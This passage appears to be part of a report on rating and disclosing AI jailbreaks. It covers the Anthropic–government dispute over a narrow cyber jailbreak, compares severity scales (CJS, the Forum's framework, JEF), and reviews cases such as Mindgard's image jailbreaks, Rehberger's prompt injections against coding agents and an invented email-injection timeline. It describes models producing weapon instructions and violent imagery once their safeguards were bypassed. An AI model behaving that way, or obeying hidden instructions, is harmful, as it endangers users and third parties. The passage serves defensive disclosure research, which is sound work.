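The government published much less about its reasons. An unnamed official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, said Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated, and that the government would never have issued the order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. The Executive Brief also relayed a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The evidence for the suspicion was unclear. If it was right, it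 would explain the hurry, but a weaker model might have helped the group just as much.

Talks continued for two weeks. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organizations, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company about "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

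### What the evidence supports

By then, Anthropic had named the weaker models that matched Fable 5 in its tests. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 were among those that found the same vulnerabilities, and eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the attack demonstration. If these results are correct, the technique gave attackers essentially nothing they couldn't already get from weaker models.

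Anthropic is the only source for nearly all of this, and for how reliably its new classifier, trained with the government's help, blocks Amazon's technique. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That would be a striking judgment from the department whose secretary had just announced the end of the controls, but the public has it only through Anthropic. Moussouris's assessment is more independent, although Anthropic chose her as a reviewer.

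FAR.AI provided some outside evidence about the safeguards. It ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models and found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. But it published the result on July 29, four weeks after Fable 5 returned with the new classifier. Also, a model that resists universal jailbreaks can still have a narrow weakness like the one Amazon found.

Anthropic's descriptions of the finding were also not quite consistent. On June 12 it mentioned only that the model had identified known vulnerabilities, but on June 30 it acknowledged that the model had also written attack code in one case. It still described the whole finding as routine defensive work within a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block as a precaution. Anthropic's later list of what Fable 5 should refuse puts developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability)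 in a high-risk category outside that margin. Amazon's researchers therefore seem to have got past a safeguard against high-risk requests at least once.

On the published evidence, a safeguard failed narrowly and the failure hardly mattered. Taking the product away from all its users was a disproportionate response. The government may have had evidence it did not release, but the only hint of this is the suspicion about China.

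The fix probably did very little to limit what attackers could do, because requests blocked by the new classifier go to Opus 4.8, which, according to Anthropic's tests, can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same attack code. It also caused more false alarms for ordinary programmers. RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026) noted that some of their routine tasks, including debugging, would also go to Opus 4.8.

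### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic pointed out that the two sides had no common standard for judging how bad the jailbreak was, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early version of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

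A rater scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level results, or for speeding up experts significantly, where misuse would have severe consequences. If only some of the outputs work and picking them out takes expertise, the score falls.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
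- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once the attacker knows it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

The rater adds up the scores to get a provisional level, then can raise that level but not lower it. The rater might raise it because a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, for example, or because the developer has no quick way to stop the technique.

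A score of zero for capability gain sets the rating at CJS-0, whatever the scores on the other axes. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a common piece of logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would get a more severe rating. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw. The model does the same thing in both cases, so a rating means little without its date and a list of the tools used for comparison.

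Amazon's finding shows how much the rating depends on capability gain. The finding would score high on ease of use and ease of discovery, because it took only three ordinary words. But Anthropic's tests imply a capability gain of zero, which would make it CJS-0. An official who believed that Fable 5 had offered even a small advantage over other models could rate it much higher. The scale would have narrowed the dispute to whether that advantage existed, which somebody could test, but would not have settled it.

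Anthropic had an obvious interest in making capability gain the deciding factor, since it had just spent weeks arguing that Amazon's finding provided none. The rule is still sensible, because a scale that didn't account for other available tools would lead companies to rush to block what any free scanner can already do.

One weakness of the rule is that ratings could fall across the industry while the danger grew. When one company releases a powerful model with poor safeguards, attackers everywhere have a better tool, so jailbreaking any other company's model gains them less. Anthropic's draft compares a jailbreak with "comparable publicly deployed resources", but does not specify whether those include a competitor's model that somebody has already jailbroken.

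### The Forum's framework and 0DIN's score

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Ferreira compared it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws (*New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, 2026).

Kumari lists the Forum's four factors as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. They closely resemble the four axes used by Anthropic, which is a member of the Forum along with OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. A shared scale would let these companies compare findings, but it will also rate their own products. The Forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks and is taking public comments until December 21, 2026, so the details may change. Outside testers have good reason to comment because developers may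 use the framework to decide how quickly to respond to their reports.

0DIN built its score, known as JEF, for a different purpose. It ranks jailbreak techniques by how widely they work and how good the resulting answers are, on a scale from 0 to 10:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique defeats, and BM is the share of tested models it defeats. RT (retargetability) is the share of tested subjects on which the technique works, or zero if it cannot move from one subject to another. FD (fidelity) is the average quality of the answers. Separate scoring modules rate each answer from 0 to 100 by how much prohibited content it contains (Thal, 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion*).

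In 0DIN's own example, a technique works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with an average quality of 80 percent. The four terms are 0.15, 0.105, 0.2 and 0.24, which add up to 0.695 and give a score of 6.95.

The second decimal place in a JEF score suggests more precision than the method has. For its bounty program, 0DIN caps the number of models in the calculation. The cap was 10 in *Quantifying the Unruly*, 0DIN's earlier description of the score, and is now 31. Counting the example's seven successes out of 31 models instead of 10 lowers the score from 6.95 to 6.24, even though the technique is the same. So anyone who quotes a JEF score should say which models and subjects it covers.

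0DIN also requires a technique to work on at least one model from a company other than xAI, Mistral or Cohere, because it found that these companies' models break their own content policies too readily. This is a sensible check, since getting past a very weak safeguard is little evidence that a technique is effective.

| Question | Anthropic's CJS | The Forum's framework | 0DIN's JEF |
|---|---|---|---|
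| Does it give attackers something new? | Yes, and zero ends the rating | Yes | No |
| How widely does it work? | Across targets and kinds of attack | Scope of the capability | Across vendors, models and subjects |
| How easy is it to use? | Yes | Yes | No |
| How easy is it to find? | Yes | Yes | No |
| How good are the answers? | Affects capability gain | Not a separate factor | 30 percent of the score |

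None of the three suits the demonstrations that most often reach the public. The Chevrolet and DPD chatbots gave no one a dangerous capability, and Anthropic's scale covers only cybersecurity. Anthropic also excludes techniques that reveal a system prompt (it publishes its own models' prompts anyway), so neither Kevin Liu's extraction of Bing's instructions nor Pliny's supposed copy of Fable 5's would count.

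Kumari cites a Microsoft principle that is more useful for chatbots connected to customer records or other software. Microsoft recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorized access to data, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. If a simple trick reveals a stranger's order, the shop should fix the flaw urgently, even if the trick wouldn't score highly on any jailbreak scale.

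### One finding on two scales

In a hypothetical test, one way of phrasing requests gets past the safeguards of 8 of 10 models, including at least one from each of the 5 vendors. It works on all 3 subjects tested, one of which is cybersecurity, and the answers average 90 percent for quality. But every answer is already in ordinary textbooks, and the cybersecurity answers only point out old flaws that free scanners also detect.

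The JEF score is 10 × (0.25 + 0.12 + 0.3 + 0.27), or 9.4 out of 10. The same finding rates CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale because it provides no capability gain.

JEF can also give a serious jailbreak a low score. Suppose a jailbreak works on only one of the 10 models and fails on other subjects, but gets that model to reveal a critical, previously unknown flaw in software that millions of companies use. Even if its answers were perfect, its JEF score would be 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0 + 0.3), or 3.65. Anthropic's draft specifically allows a rater to raise the severity level for such a discovery, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

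Both scores are correct in these cases because the scales measure different things. JEF measures how badly safeguards failed, which matters to developers because a technique that extracts textbook material today might extract something worse from a more capable model. CJS estimates how much danger the failure causes now. A security firm that announces a 9.4 without explaining this difference will alarm people who think the score measures danger, and a developer that announces a CJS-0 may suggest that its safeguards worked.

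Testers can avoid both problems by stating the facts behind a rating, including the success rate, the models tested and the comparison with other tools. Readers can then disagree with the rating without repeating the whole test.

### How publication changes the rating

If a severity scale counts how easy a jailbreak is to discover, a tester can raise the rating of a finding by publishing it. On Anthropic's scale, a confidential technique scores 0 for discoverability, and the same technique gets the full score once it is public. The Forum's factor for ease of discovery could have a similar effect. JEF has no such factor, so publishing a jailbreak does not change its JEF score.

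It makes sense to rate a weakness as more severe after publication, because more attackers can use a technique once they can read about it. But this complicates arguments over who is to blame. A developer could rate a private report as low, delay the fix, and then cite the higher rating after publication as proof that the tester caused the danger. The tester could answer that the weakness already existed and that the developer had time to fix it.

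A finding may also rate low partly because nobody else knows about it, in which case the tester cannot use that rating to argue that publishing it would be harmless. To account for this, the tester can rate the finding twice before deciding whether to publish, once as a secret and once as if the full technique were already public. If the capability gain is zero, both ratings on Anthropic's scale will be CJS-0, and discoverability gives no reason to keep the technique secret. If the second rating is much higher, the tester needs to tell the developer about the weakness before telling anyone else.

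## Reporting the weakness before publishing

In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI), the maker of the chatbot Grok, to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots, some with redacted evidence that the model had explained step by step how to build a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) use this experience to argue that researchers have no reliable way to report jailbreaks.

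When coordinated disclosure goes well, the tester finds the right recipient, sends a report, gets an acknowledgment and agrees on a publication date. If the company stops responding, the tester tries other channels before publishing. Software companies and security researchers worked out this routine over decades, and parts of it don't work well for chatbots.

### Whom to tell

The best recipient for a report is whoever can stop the harm fastest. If a shop's chatbot promises discounts that don't exist, the report should go to the shop or the vendor that supplied the chatbot. If a model helps with something its safeguards should block, the report should go to the model's developer. A tester who can't tell which part failed can write to both.

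Many companies keep a file called security.txt at a standard place on their website to tell testers where to report. Anthropic's file lists a reporting form, an expiry date and a link to the company's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025). That policy covers only conventional security flaws and gives a separate email address for jailbreaks. The May 2026 rules of Anthropic's security bounty give a different address for jailbreaks, so a careful tester would write to both.

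A technique that works on one model often works on others. Anthropic asks testers to send a separate report to each affected company and promises never to restrict such reports. If a tester tells only one company and publishes after that company fixes the weakness, attackers can use the technique on competitors' models that are still unprotected because their makers were never warned. It is safer to try the technique on a few other models first, where their terms allow it, and to set one publication date for all the affected companies.

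### What the report should contain

A standard form would save testers and companies some guesswork. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Appel and 32 others, proposes one. Longpre and Appel summarize the proposal in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The tester would state which system they used and when, what went wrong, how to reproduce it and which policies the behavior violates. Tags would help the company decide what to handle first. If the flaw lies in the model's answers, the tester should also state how often the bad answers appear.

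Ashley Beauchamp could have filled in most of this form for DPD, including the policy, because the chatbot had mentioned a rule against swearing. He could not have given a success rate from one conversation, but a report like that would still be worth sending if he made clear that the rate was unknown.

Companies add their own requirements. Anthropic wants each report to cover one flaw and include any suggested repair and any plans to publish. Under its May 2026 rules, it may close false or theoretical reports that come from automated scanners or AI, so testers must validate each flaw and supply a working demonstration. When Anthropic reports flaws in other people's software, it aims to have a human review each report and to suggest a repair where it can, and chatbot testers could do the same.

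Leaks of personal data need special care because a chatbot can invent a convincing customer. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes a report to OpenAI about ChatGPT exposing data across accounts. He calls the difficulty of telling a real breach from an invented one an "ambiguity problem". Uzonyi says the report had to be reopened before OpenAI validated it, gave it the highest priority and paid $2,000. Testing with two accounts and data the tester made up avoids much of this ambiguity, especially if the details are unusual.

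*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* also includes a checklist for testers and asks developers to publish rules of engagement, with a safe harbor for people who follow them. Longpre and Appel want developers to let testers report anonymously and stay in contact while the company reproduces and fixes the flaw. They note that many companies offer only an email address, which doesn't allow this. They recommend platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, whose staff helped write the paper. Those companies would gain from the recommendation, but anonymous testers still need a way to receive questions.

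### Agreeing on a date

Anthropic promises to acknowledge security submissions within three business days. An automated reply shows only that the report arrived, not that a person has read it, so the tester should ask whether anyone has reproduced the flaw and who is handling it.

The next decision is when to publish. CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, has accepted reports of software flaws and coordinated repairs between vendors since 1988. It usually gives vendors 45 days before publishing. The 90-day convention comes mainly from Project Zero, a team that Google set up in 2014 to look for flaws in widely used software. To keep vendors from delaying indefinitely, Project Zero gave them 90 days and then published whether or not they had a fix.

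Waiting 90 days before publishing is a reasonable compromise when engineers have to find a programming error, test a correction and get users to install it. A chatbot runs on the company's own servers, so a developer can block a particular prompt for everyone in days. But that block may fail if somebody changes a few words, and a complete repair may not exist. The weakness may therefore remain after 90 days even if the company has worked hard to fix it.

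Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI ChatGPT Improper Input Validation Model Policy Bypass Vulnerability* (2023) was an early attempt to treat a chatbot like ordinary software. It describes a way to get ChatGPT to write about people in a picture against OpenAI's policy. The advisory rates the flaw 6.5 on the standard severity scale for software and blames a failure to validate the user's text properly. Validating text for a chatbot is harder than checking that a date is a date, because nobody can list every sentence that might get the model to break a rule.

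Some chatbot flaws have a clear fix. OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025) records that the security company Radware found a way to steal Gmail data through instructions hidden in emails, and that OpenAI patched the flaw after Radware disclosed it. OpenAI could prevent this theft without making its models immune to every hidden instruction.

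Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a Google statement that jailbreaks are a poor fit for disclosure programs because repairing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They disagree, pointing to methods that let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if repairs do take years, developers still need to know which attacks currently work.

The tester and the company can agree on a separate date for each measure. A few weeks is often enough to block the reported technique or disconnect a chatbot from people's mailboxes. A longer embargo makes sense if the company names a further change it is working on. The hardest cases are jailbreaks with no foreseeable fix. Publishing one of these on day 90 follows the convention but could be worse than publishing one the company has fixed.

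Anthropic's rules for security flaws require testers to wait for the company's written confirmation before they publish, but set no deadline for the company to give it. A tester should therefore propose a date in the first message.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accept

The channels differ most in how they treat jailbreaks. The table covers the main channels as of mid-2026. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids the tester to reveal what it covers.

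| Channel | In scope | Payment | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, and some other abuse risks | Yes | No NDA announced |
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program | Universal biology jailbreaks, from accepted applicants | $50,000, less for partial success | NDA covers prompts, answers, findings and messages |
| Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal biology jailbreaks, from accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | NDA covers even repaired jailbreaks |
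| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak program | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, from anyone | None | No NDA, but the tester coordinates the date with Anthropic |
| Google's feedback buttons and legal form | Harmful or unlawful answers | None | None |

OpenAI accepts reports of prompt injection in its safety program only if the attack works at least half the time. The program excludes jailbreaks, including those that only produce rude language or facts easily found with a search engine. OpenAI may still reward the report of a flaw outside its list if the flaw leads directly to user harm and the company can take a specific step to fix it.

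Biology is the exception. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer five test questions. It accepted applications for two months from April 23. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and doubled the reward. Testers must still apply and sign an NDA.

Anthropic decides what a biology jailbreak is worth with an internal grading rubric, at its sole discretion. Its cyber program, which it opened after the dispute over Amazon's report on Fable 5, is much more permissive about publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that participants may also report the same jailbreak to other developers. They think outside pressure explains the difference between Anthropic's two programs better than the severity of the risk. That is plausible, but a working biology jailbreak may also be harder to publish safely.

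To report a weakness to Google, Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the options inside the product. A user can mark an answer with a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form explaining why it is unlawful. Neither option has room to describe the method, and Google does not guarantee any action. Yet Google responded in detail when Nassi and colleagues reported their calendar attacks. Companies seem to take researchers more seriously when they show that an attacker could reach another person's data than when they report that a chatbot gave a forbidden answer.

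### The argument that reporting is broken

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's main complaints are that many developers have no official channel for reporting jailbreaks, that the best-paid channels require broad NDAs, and that developers grade the findings themselves. They write that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta explicitly exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programs they have.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper worry about the NDAs because a tester who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not know whether the contract allows them to warn the other companies. Governments may never hear of it either. Letting developers grade the severity of attacks on their own models adds a conflict of interest, since a developer that boasts about its safeguards has a reason to call a successful attack minor. Gleave runs FAR.AI and has contacts at many developers, but he and Barton-Cooper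 write that companies still contest his team's severity ratings and set their own repair timetables.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain why some reports go unanswered. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company that documents a risk creates a record that could later help someone prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no evidence that this fear explains any particular case, and an overworked safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

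Much of FAR.AI's evidence comes from its own experience, and it tests models for developers and governments, so it could gain from a larger role for outsiders. It also slightly overstates the case when it says that a researcher outside the bounty programs has nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak, since Anthropic accepts jailbreak reports by email. But that option may be little help, because the researchers behind the cipher attacks wrote to Anthropic twice and got no meaningful feedback.

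They propose modest changes for developers. NDAs would cover full prompts and harmful answers, but testers could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set period. Testers could also warn governments and other affected developers. Developers would publish their grading rubrics and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals. Reporting channels would stay open all year and cover more kinds of harm. Companies would also share data on jailbreaks, as members of the Frontier Model Forum have already agreed to do.

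In the long run, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse. A tester would report a jailbreak once, and the clearinghouse would grade it, tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the tester publish, pay a bounty funded by the developers, and release statistics on how long repairs took.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposes something similar, a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would send each report to everyone in the supply chain who could act on it, from training data suppliers to app makers, and eventually to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would set the embargo and help settle requests for more time. This would be particularly useful for chatbots, because outsiders can rarely find out which products run on an affected model.

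Either body would hold working attacks on many companies' models at once, so a leak could do more damage than one from a single developer. It would need tight security and careful checks on who had access. A smaller version already exists. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it early-stage, and it can't make a developer respond.

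### Mindgard, OpenAI and the BBC

Mindgard is a British company that sells red-teaming. In early May 2026 it examined a prompt people were sharing because it got ChatGPT to produce odd, funny pictures. Its researcher Jim Nightingale found that small changes to the wording produced images of sexual violence, torture and death. The people in the images were AI-generated adults.

Mindgard sent its findings to OpenAI that month and received an automated reply. The researchers believed OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got around the block. They took the finding to the BBC. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company announced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt". Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a reprint of the BBC's June 18 report, adds that the researchers said further small changes still produced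 disturbing images. The BBC saw how the prompt worked but did not publish it.

OpenAI had apparently still not answered Mindgard itself by June 22, according to Malwarebytes. On July 14, Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* reported that minor variations of the prompt still worked. Mindgard suspected that OpenAI had added a simple classifier without changing the model's underlying tendency, but outsiders can't check this.

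The BBC's question led OpenAI to answer publicly and add a safeguard, which is more than the private report seems to have achieved, but the repair was incomplete. Mindgard's earlier *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) describes a way to put real people into sexualized images, which the company reported on January 28 and published only 22 days later, on February 19. OpenAI told the BBC that it had fixed a flaw, apparently this one, that let users create nude deepfakes, but the researchers showed the BBC a new image they had made another way.

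Mindgard's descriptions of the prompt do not quite match. The company's founder, Peter Garraghan, told the BBC that the prompt was "a perfectly innocent-looking instruction". In July the company wrote that it had not asked for violent or sexual images, but had told the model that its guardrails were gone. The failure is serious under either description, though a user would be less likely to trigger it by accident than the word "innocent" suggests.

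The prompt also worked on other models. Mindgard got nude and bloody images from Grok on June 11, wrote to SpaceXAI's safety address the next day and again received an automated reply. It published 32 days later and gave the story to Axios as an exclusive. According to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), SpaceXAI did not respond to the reporters either.

Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts could succeed, and it had sent Axios a video of the jailbreak working the previous weekend. The two accounts are consistent if the prompt works only occasionally, but neither Axios nor Mindgard said how many times it had tried the prompt.

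Some readers thought Mindgard was advertising. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, could not reproduce the results and called Mindgard's account sensationalized, presumably because the company sells security. The suspicion has some basis, since one of the "key takeaways" in Mindgard's July post is that organizations need independent AI red teaming, which Mindgard sells. The commenter also found it unprofessional that Nightingale had described himself as shaken and in tears, but this objection is unfair because people who review violent images can be harmed by them.

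Mindgard had still reported each flaw before publishing it. Going to the BBC about ChatGPT was defensible because OpenAI had the details and the first block had failed. It would be easier to defend if Mindgard had published the date of its May report and any later attempts to reach OpenAI. OpenAI had at most about seven weeks to respond, and perhaps much less.

### The Month of AI Bugs

Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, put pressure on many companies at once. In August 2025 he published a series on his blog, Embrace the Red, about weaknesses in AI agents. Most of the posts covered coding agents, which write and run software for a programmer. In the worst cases, an attacker could take control of the programmer's computer by hiding instructions in something the agent read.

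Before publishing, Rehberger reported the flaws he found in each coding agent he reviewed to its vendor. Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), his introduction to the series, describes how the vendors responded. Many fixed their products quickly, some within days. Others ignored his reports for months, and a few stopped answering. Some flaws were still unfixed when he began publishing.

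Johann Rehberger had planned more than 20 posts and ended up with 29. In *The Summer of Johann*, published in mid-August, Willison (2025) listed ten affected products and tools, including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google Jules, and called the series a "fantastic and horrifying demonstration" of how widespread prompt injection remained.

It is harder to see what each vendor had repaired. Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up*, which lists all 29 posts, marks only two flaws as fixed, both in the coding agent Amp Code. The entries for Claude Code and GitHub Copilot include CVE numbers, which identify flaws in a public catalog but don't show whether users are safe from them. The list gives no status for the remaining products, so programmers who use them have to read further to find out whether to worry. Including the dates each flaw was reported and repaired would have solved this and shown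 which vendors were slow.

Rehberger was open about wanting to apply pressure. Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), the series' website, states that it aims to expose unresponsive vendors and shorten the time companies take to assess and fix flaws. Publishing on many products together helped, because a company has trouble explaining why it needs months to fix a prompt injection when several competitors have fixed similar ones within days.

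Rehberger's readers could also act on the information. Programmers can stop using an agent, keep passwords away from it or insist on approving each action, and his post on the coding agent Cline included advice on protecting data. People who might see a violent image from ChatGPT have no comparable options. Rehberger therefore had a stronger case than Mindgard for publishing an unrepaired flaw, although Mindgard's images drew far more attention from the general press.

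### When silence justifies publication

One unanswered email is a poor reason to publish, because the message may have gone to the wrong team. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found they had to contact people they knew at the companies to get attention. Someone without such contacts can try a second address, then the vendor or developer behind the product, then CERT/CC. Each message should repeat the publication date.

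Testers should not use the publication date as a threat. Anthropic's rules forbid them to demand payment as a condition of disclosure or to threaten to disclose a flaw irresponsibly. A tester who names a date in the first report and asks for nothing in return is giving notice, but a date that appears only after an argument about a bounty looks like blackmail.

If a company hasn't replied after several attempts and a reasonable wait, an outsider is justified in warning people who can protect themselves, but not in publishing a method that would help someone build a weapon. The company's bad behavior doesn't make the method less dangerous. Barton-Cooper handled this well. Ten months after xAI failed to answer him, he publicly described the company's silence and what the model had produced, but did not reveal his method.

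Contacting a journalist can be a sensible step between a private report and publication, as long as the tester wants the weakness fixed more than they want a story. One sign of this is that the tester would delay the article if the company made a specific promise with a date. Another is that the tester gives the journalist the whole record, including the failed attempts and the correspondence. Reporters should also run their own test where they safely can, as Axios did, and print the result even if it weakens the story.

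When a testing company gives one outlet an exclusive on the same day it publishes its own blog post, the disclosure looks more like marketing. Mindgard's Grok story fits that description, although SpaceXAI had ignored the report for a month and readers had good reason to hear about the weakness. A tester with something to sell should be able to justify the publication date by more than the lack of a reply.

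### An example timeline

In this invented case, a travel company offers its customers an assistant, built by an outside vendor, that reads their booking emails. A tester finds that it obeys instructions hidden in an email. If the vendor, like the travel company, had ignored the tester, the tester could reasonably have contacted a journalist in mid-February, two weeks before the planned publication.

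| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the tester decides, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, January 11 | On a test account with invented bookings, the assistant sends trip details to an outside address in 31 of 50 attempts. | Report it to the travel company, which can disconnect the assistant from mailboxes at once. |
| Tuesday, January 12 | The tester sends the report and gets an automated reply. | Propose publication on March 2. Seven weeks is enough, because disconnecting the assistant takes hours and customers are exposed until then. |
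| Tuesday, January 19 | Nobody has answered. | Write to a second address and to the head of security by name. Keep the date. |
| Tuesday, January 26 | Still no answer. | Send the report to the vendor and to CERT/CC. Leave the press out of it, because the vendor has not yet had a chance to act. |
| Thursday, January 28 | The vendor confirms the flaw and mentions that 12 other travel companies use the assistant. | Ask the vendor to warn all of them. |
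| Thursday, February 4 | The vendor disconnects the assistant from every customer's mailbox. | Wait for March 2. Nobody is at risk for now, and the vendor is working on a filter. |
| Tuesday, February 23 | The vendor reconnects the mailboxes with the filter in place. A reworded instruction still works in 4 of 50 attempts. The vendor asks for 90 more days. | Agree to two more weeks, until March 16, because the vendor promises a specific change: the assistant will ask users before it sends anything. Refuse 90 days, because mailboxes are exposed again. |
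| Friday, March 12 | The vendor introduces the confirmation step. | Offer the story to a reporter for March 16, with the full record. The vendor no longer needs pressure, but people who use similar assistants need the warning. |
| Tuesday, March 16 | The tester publishes. | Credit the vendor for the repair, and state that hidden instructions can still sometimes influence the assistant. |

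## Choosing how much detail to publish

The tester in this example publishes on March 16, after the vendor adds its confirmation step. The article could be a two-sentence warning, or it could include the exact email that made the assistant send out people's trip details. These two versions would help different readers, but people often argue about publication as if it were a yes-or-no decision.

### Five levels of release

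The least a tester can publish is that a weakness exists, for example that a named travel assistant leaks booking details. Naming the class of weakness reveals more, such as that the assistant obeys instructions hidden in emails. A tester can also publish redacted output, which shows what the chatbot did but leaves out the prompt and any dangerous part of the answer. A full method includes the exact text and steps, so readers can repeat the attack. With a ready-to-use tool, people can carry out the attack without understanding it.

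| Level | Defenders who gain | Attackers who gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fact of a weakness | Users, who can stop relying on the product | Hardly any, unless the news tells them where to look |
| Class of weakness | Businesses with similar products | Skilled ones who had missed the idea |
| Redacted output | Buyers, journalists and officials who have to judge the claim | Few, if the redaction is careful |
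| Full method | Researchers and other developers who want to run the test | Anyone who can copy and paste |
| Ready-to-use tool | Companies that test their own products | Those with the least skill or patience |

Barton-Cooper published nothing more detailed than redacted output when he wrote about Grok, and Mindgard did the same with ChatGPT. The people who posted screenshots of the Chevrolet chatbot published a full method, probably without thinking about it.

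These levels of detail are further apart in ordinary software, where an expert may need days to turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. A jailbreak can be a few lines of text, and describing a very short one may give it away. Once the press had described the three-word request behind Amazon's finding on Fable 5, readers hardly needed the original report. To check a draft, a tester can ask a colleague who has never seen the method to reproduce the result from it. The draft gives away the method if the colleague succeeds within an afternoon.

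Releasing a tool helps attackers even when the prompt is already public, because the tool can repeat an attack that rarely works or keep rewording one that the developer has blocked. SecurityWeek gives the example of Mirai, malware that hijacked internet-connected devices in 2016. Copycat versions appeared after open-source communities got hold of its source code.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

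*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. The paper responded to a dispute that began in February 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that researchers often withhold details of a software flaw for only about a month.

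Shevlane and Dafoe objected that AI researchers had borrowed such arguments from computer security without checking whether they fit. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because programmers can usually fix it within weeks and send users the patch over the internet. Flaws in other fields can be harder to fix. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* describes how a researcher with a computer security background published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key in 2003. He acknowledged that only replacing the master-key system would fully solve the problem, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

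Shevlane and Dafoe's framework begins with whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. They reject the related excuse that another researcher would soon publish the same thing, because every researcher could make that excuse. They suggest asking what decision you would want the whole field to make.

It also matters whether each side can use the knowledge. Attackers gain most when they are capable enough to apply it but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Working attack code and the full text of a jailbreak both extend this zone to people with very little skill. The name of a new class of weakness mostly helps people who could work out the rest.

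Finally, how much detail to publish depends on whether a repair exists and how hard it is to distribute. The weakness may be superficial or fundamental to the system. A company can change its own website in one place, but someone has to replace locks building by building.

How much detail to publish about a chatbot manipulation depends heavily on which defenders the tester wants to help. The developer needs the full method to reproduce the failure, but can get it in a private report. Users need to know only what to avoid. Publishing the full method therefore mainly helps other defenders, such as rival developers, researchers and businesses with similar products, when the tester can't reach them privately.

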